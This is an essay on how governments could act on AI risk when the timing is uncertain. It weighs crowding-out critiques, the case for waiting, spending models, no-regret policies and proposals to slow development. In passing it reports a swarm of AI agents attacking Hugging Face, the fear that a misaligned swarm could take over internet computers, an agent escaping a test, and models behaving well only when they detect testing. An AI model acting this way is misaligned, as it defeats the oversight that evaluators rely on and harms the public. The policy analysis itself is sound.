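Governments have to set budgets and pass laws before anyone knows whether or when AI will become dangerous. Some measures, such as incident reporting and help for people who lose their jobs, are useful whether the danger comes soon, later or never. But slowing AI development is justified only if there is a real chance that the danger comes early. Some critics think that even discussing a distant catastrophe does harm, because it takes attention away from problems that AI is causing now.

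### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harm?

*Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday while AI already posed risks. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, made a milder complaint in November 2026. He told Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, that people should obviously worry about an apocalypse but were neglecting a thousand other things. He wants governments to encourage firms to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them.

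Marcus (2026) argues in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that a decade of "Doomer" talk has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more after every warning. He considers that concentration of power highly dangerous in itself. But Anthropic's revenue also grew about twelvefold in a year, which gave investors another reason to put in money, and Marcus doesn't separate the two causes.

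*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on whether news about AI catastrophe makes people care less about present harms. The experiments ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and the rest in Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI catastrophe, others five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the items differed in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, or how much they would matter.

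Reading about AI catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but it did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. In the second experiment, those who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was just short of statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. The third and largest experiment found no such drop. Even people who had just read about catastrophe thought present harms were more likely.

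This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint. But a participant can raise one rating without lowering another, while a committee has limited time, so if it holds ten hearings on extinction, it has ten fewer to hold on unemployment. Researchers would have to compare legislators' agendas, bills and budgets before and after a wave of warnings to find out whether that happens. Five headlines are also much less exposure than the months of coverage Mollick was complaining about, and the experiments did not test Marcus's claim about investors.

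*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that concern about one AI risk usually adds to concern about others. That is plausible where one law addresses both. For example, a duty to report incidents could cover both a biased hiring tool and an agent that escapes from a test. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public action, but that concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, campaigners who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk about jobs too.

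### The case for waiting

In his 2019 conversation with AI Impacts, Hanson accepted that AI would one day deserve a lot of effort but thought it was too early, because people will know more about the problem later and will have more to spend on it if they save money now. If the economy grows by 2% a year, people a century from now will be about seven times as rich. Hanson also thought that engineers usually anticipate problems best when they have a concrete design to study. He suggested that people in the year 1000 would have had no idea what to work on if asked to found a research field on nuclear war or social media addiction.

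He also thought early alarm could do harm, because people who hear warnings for decades before the problem is acute may learn to dismiss them as scaremongering and ignore them when it becomes acute.

Hanson's argument about designs was stronger in 2019 than it is now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), thinks that slowing AI down made little sense in 2023 for much the same reason. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or attack anything effectively, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do break into computers, and researchers can examine how and why. Hanson's argument would become stronger again if human-level AI turned out to need a completely different design.

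Hanson also said that people should build a research field only shortly before they need it. That still means starting early, because fields take time to grow. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord recalls that about ten years ago Allan Dafoe was still trying to turn the idea of AI governance into a field, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Legislatures are also slow, and Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

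Hanson advised waiting to prepare unless AI could arrive suddenly and unpredictably. In that case, people would have to prepare early because they might get no later chance. He thought such an arrival unlikely but not impossible, so his case for waiting depends on being fairly sure about the date.

### When early action pays

Ord doubts that anyone can be so sure. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date for it is 2038, and his 80% range runs from three to 100 years away, which leaves a one in ten chance that it takes more than a century. He warns against using a range like this to justify choosing a favourite date. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year has to take an eruption into account, even though it probably won't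 happen. Waiting for the uncertainty to clear doesn't work either, because it may not clear until the events have begun.

A simple calculation shows when a small chance of an early date justifies acting now. Suppose there is a 10% chance that dangerous AI arrives within ten years and a 90% chance that it arrives later. Preparing costs $10 billion. If the danger comes early, only preparations made now will help. If it comes later, people could have waited and spent the money then, so starting now saves them only the part of the work that is still useful. Early action pays if:

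0.1 × *B* + 0.9 × *r* × *C* > *C*

Here *C* is the cost, *B* is the value of the damage that the preparations prevent if the danger comes early, and *r* is the share of the work that is still useful if the danger comes late.

| Share of the work still useful later | Damage it must prevent if the danger comes early |
|---|---|
| None | $100 billion |
| Half | $55 billion |
| 90% | $19 billion |

If an early disaster would do $10 trillion of damage, preparations that made it just one percentage point less likely would be worth $100 billion, even if they had no lasting value. So a 90% chance that the danger will arrive late is not enough reason to wait. A stronger objection is that the preparations might not work, in which case they would waste money whatever the odds. The chance that the danger never comes has the same effect as a lower *r*.

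The same reasoning supports slow projects, which some people think there is no time for. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect. He gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so a book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He thinks governments do too little to prepare for an early arrival, while people who already work on AI risk may neglect projects that take five years or more. He also advises against basing plans on today's leading companies and politicians, since both could be different by 2035.

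### How much is it worth spending?

American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that price, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) builds a model on this observation. In its main case, AI poses a single 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. Spending can at most halve that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would cut it by a quarter. The best amount to spend is then 15.8% of GDP every year until the danger arrives, or 10.2% if the danger is 20 years away.

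Nobody knows the right inputs, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different ones. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1% of GDP a year, but in a third of the simulations it was zero. Those were mostly cases where the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it.

The date affects this result by changing the size of the risk. A 10% chance that dangerous AI arrives within the decade, multiplied by a 10% chance of extinction if it does, gives the 1% risk of extinction in Jones's main case. If the chance of extinction after an early arrival is only 1%, the overall risk is 0.1%, and optimal spending in the same model is zero.

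Jones's main case counts only the benefit to people alive today, so it is a poor guide to the more distant threat in the second prediction. A 40-year-old has almost no personal stake in what happens in 2126. The case for spending now on a threat that far away depends on caring about later generations, who will probably be richer and able to pay for some of their own protection. Jones finds that even modest concern for future people raises the best amount to spend in his main case to 29.5% of GDP, but that figure is for a danger only ten years away.

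Growiec and Prettner's estimate is also large. In their model, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid the risk, even if the risk is as low as the least worried AI experts think.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no set of similar past events to count, as a car insurer does, and no exact model for working out the odds, as a poker player does. This is a good reason not to set a budget at 15.8% of GDP, but a weaker reason to spend almost nothing, because a guess that the probability is zero has no better foundation than a guess of 1%.

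### Measures that help under both predictions

Policies differ in how much they depend on the date. The table compares five of them.

| Policy | If AI is mainly an economic disruption | If a serious threat comes early | Cost if the threat is remote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for displaced workers | Replaces lost income and pays for retraining | Keeps society steadier, but doesn't control AI | Low if few people lose their jobs |
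| Resilience, such as stronger defences against hacking | Protects against ordinary crime and accidents | Limits damage that people can recover from | Modest, and much of it is useful anyway |
| Incident reporting | Reveals which products fail | Gives early warning | Paperwork |
| Independent testing | Finds faults before hospitals and banks rely on a system | May find dangerous behaviour before release | Fees and some delay |
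| Slowing development | Gives workers longer to adjust | Gives safety researchers more time | Later medicines and slower growth |

The first four are worth starting now whichever prediction is right, though each has limits. Payments to displaced workers would protect their living standards but would not restore the influence that people lose in gradual disempowerment. A duty to report incidents covers only those that a company notices, and Anthropic did not discover a January break-in until August.

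Narayanan and Kapoor's main answer to catastrophic risk is resilience, the capacity to take a shock and keep working, which requires preparation beforehand as well as repair afterward. Many of their proposals are what they call "no regret" policies, which help whatever AI turns out to be. Examples are protection for whistleblowers, early-warning systems, more technical expertise in government, and a stronger free press. They also want better safety nets, and suggest that governments consider taxing AI companies to support journalism and the arts.

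"AI as Normal Technology" opposes restricting powerful AI to a few companies. The knowledge needed to build it is already widespread, and the cost keeps falling. If everyone depended on the same few models, one flaw would leave them all vulnerable, just as computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows.

The main objection is that nobody recovers from extinction or a permanent loss of power. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that some of their proposals, including the release of models that anyone can download, might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these proposals cautiously and being ready to change course. But a company can't recall a model once people have copied it, so releasing downloadable models is the part of their programme least suited to an uncertain date.

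Some defences may be needed long before AI transforms the economy. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its risks forward, because an attacker who uses AI to hack the financial system, for example, has to break only one link.

### Slowing development

In his September essay, Amodei calls on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. One reason is how much AI has sped up its own development since about the summer. The other is the attack on Hugging Face, which involved about 700 OpenAI agents, according to ABC11's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026). Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

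Amodei proposes three steps. First, every leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, to the extent that they can check compliance. Amodei thinks even one or two extra years of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

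In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but objects that the industry would be policing itself under rules that suit Anthropic. Amodei cites the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent, but Karpf replies that governments require those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. He adds that evaluators who sat beside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the pay would eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop Enron's fraud.

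In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) answers part of this objection by asking for a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI can improve AI. This would give the evaluators legal backing, but it doesn't address Karpf's complaint that AI companies should not shape their own regulation.

Anthropic has also acted alone. It delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on better ones. Amodei's proposed law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful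 AI first.

Slowing down does a lot of harm if the threat is remote, because the lost time can't be recovered. Amodei himself expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Suppose a year's delay leads to a million deaths that new treatments would have prevented. If there is a 10% chance of an early danger and the delay has no benefit otherwise, it would have to save an average of 10 million lives in the early case to offset those deaths. It could do so by making a catastrophe that kills 800 million people 1.25 percentage points less likely.

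Someone could easily accept that bargain if they put the chance of such a catastrophe at 20% when dangerous AI arrives early, but not if they put it at 1%, because even removing the whole risk would then save too few lives. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* observes that people who think it silly to worry about losing control of AI will also think it silly to make sacrifices to prevent that.

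Governments could limit the harm from misjudging the date by preparing now to slow AI development if necessary. They could give independent evaluators legal access to models, decide which test results would trigger a delay, and act only if those results appeared. This would do little harm if the danger were a century away. It would fail if AI improved too quickly between tests, or if models behaved well only because they detected that they were being tested.

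A government that did impose limits might also be unable to keep risk under a cap and still end the delay by a fixed date. The AI Futures Project proposes a cap on the existential risk that each leading company may run, for example 1% a month. A company that used its full allowance would run a risk of about 11% in a year (1 − 0.99¹²). *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines proposals that set both a monthly cap and a deadline for ending the delay. Companies can meet both only if safety research makes enough progress before the deadline, and nobody yet knows how productive that research will be. If progress is too slow, the government will have to extend the delay or accept more risk.
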